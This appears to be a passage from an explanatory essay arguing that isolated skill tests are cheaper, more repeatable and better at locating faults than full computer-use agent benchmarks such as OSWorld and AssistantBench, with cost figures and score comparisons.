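Joint benchmarks are expensive to run. Opus 4.8 cost $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0, so at that rate one run through all 108 tasks costs almost $7,800, and 20 runs to measure reliability would cost over $150,000. Grading can add to the cost. Sanayei and colleagues spent about $300 to grade 100 runs with SAURON, and one of the other graders cost over $2,000. A question about a fixed image needs only one answer and a simple comparison, so a developer can afford to ask thousands after every change to a model.

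Fixed questions are also easier to repeat under the same conditions, because material such as a chart stored in a file doesn't change between tests. AssistantBench, by contrast, uses the live web. Dong and colleagues reviewed 23 of its runs, and five failed because of problems such as dead search engines and human-verification pages.

Above all, separate tests help locate faults, which a single success rate can't do. Dong and colleagues had to read whole runs to learn that planning mistakes and missed feedback caused more of the real failures than clicking the wrong thing or using a tool badly. A developer who only wants to know whether a model can read small print will get an answer much sooner by testing that skill alone.

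But the test has to match the suspected weakness. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.4's better computer use to its better visual perception. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 47.3% to 75.0%, while the score on MMMU-Pro rose only from 79.5% to 81.2%. Either something other than vision improved, or MMMU-Pro doesn't measure the kind of vision computer use requires. OpenAI also reports that full-resolution images made models better at finding and clicking the right place on a screen. Testing that skill separately, at full and reduced resolution, would show how much of the improvement came from seeing the screen more clearly.
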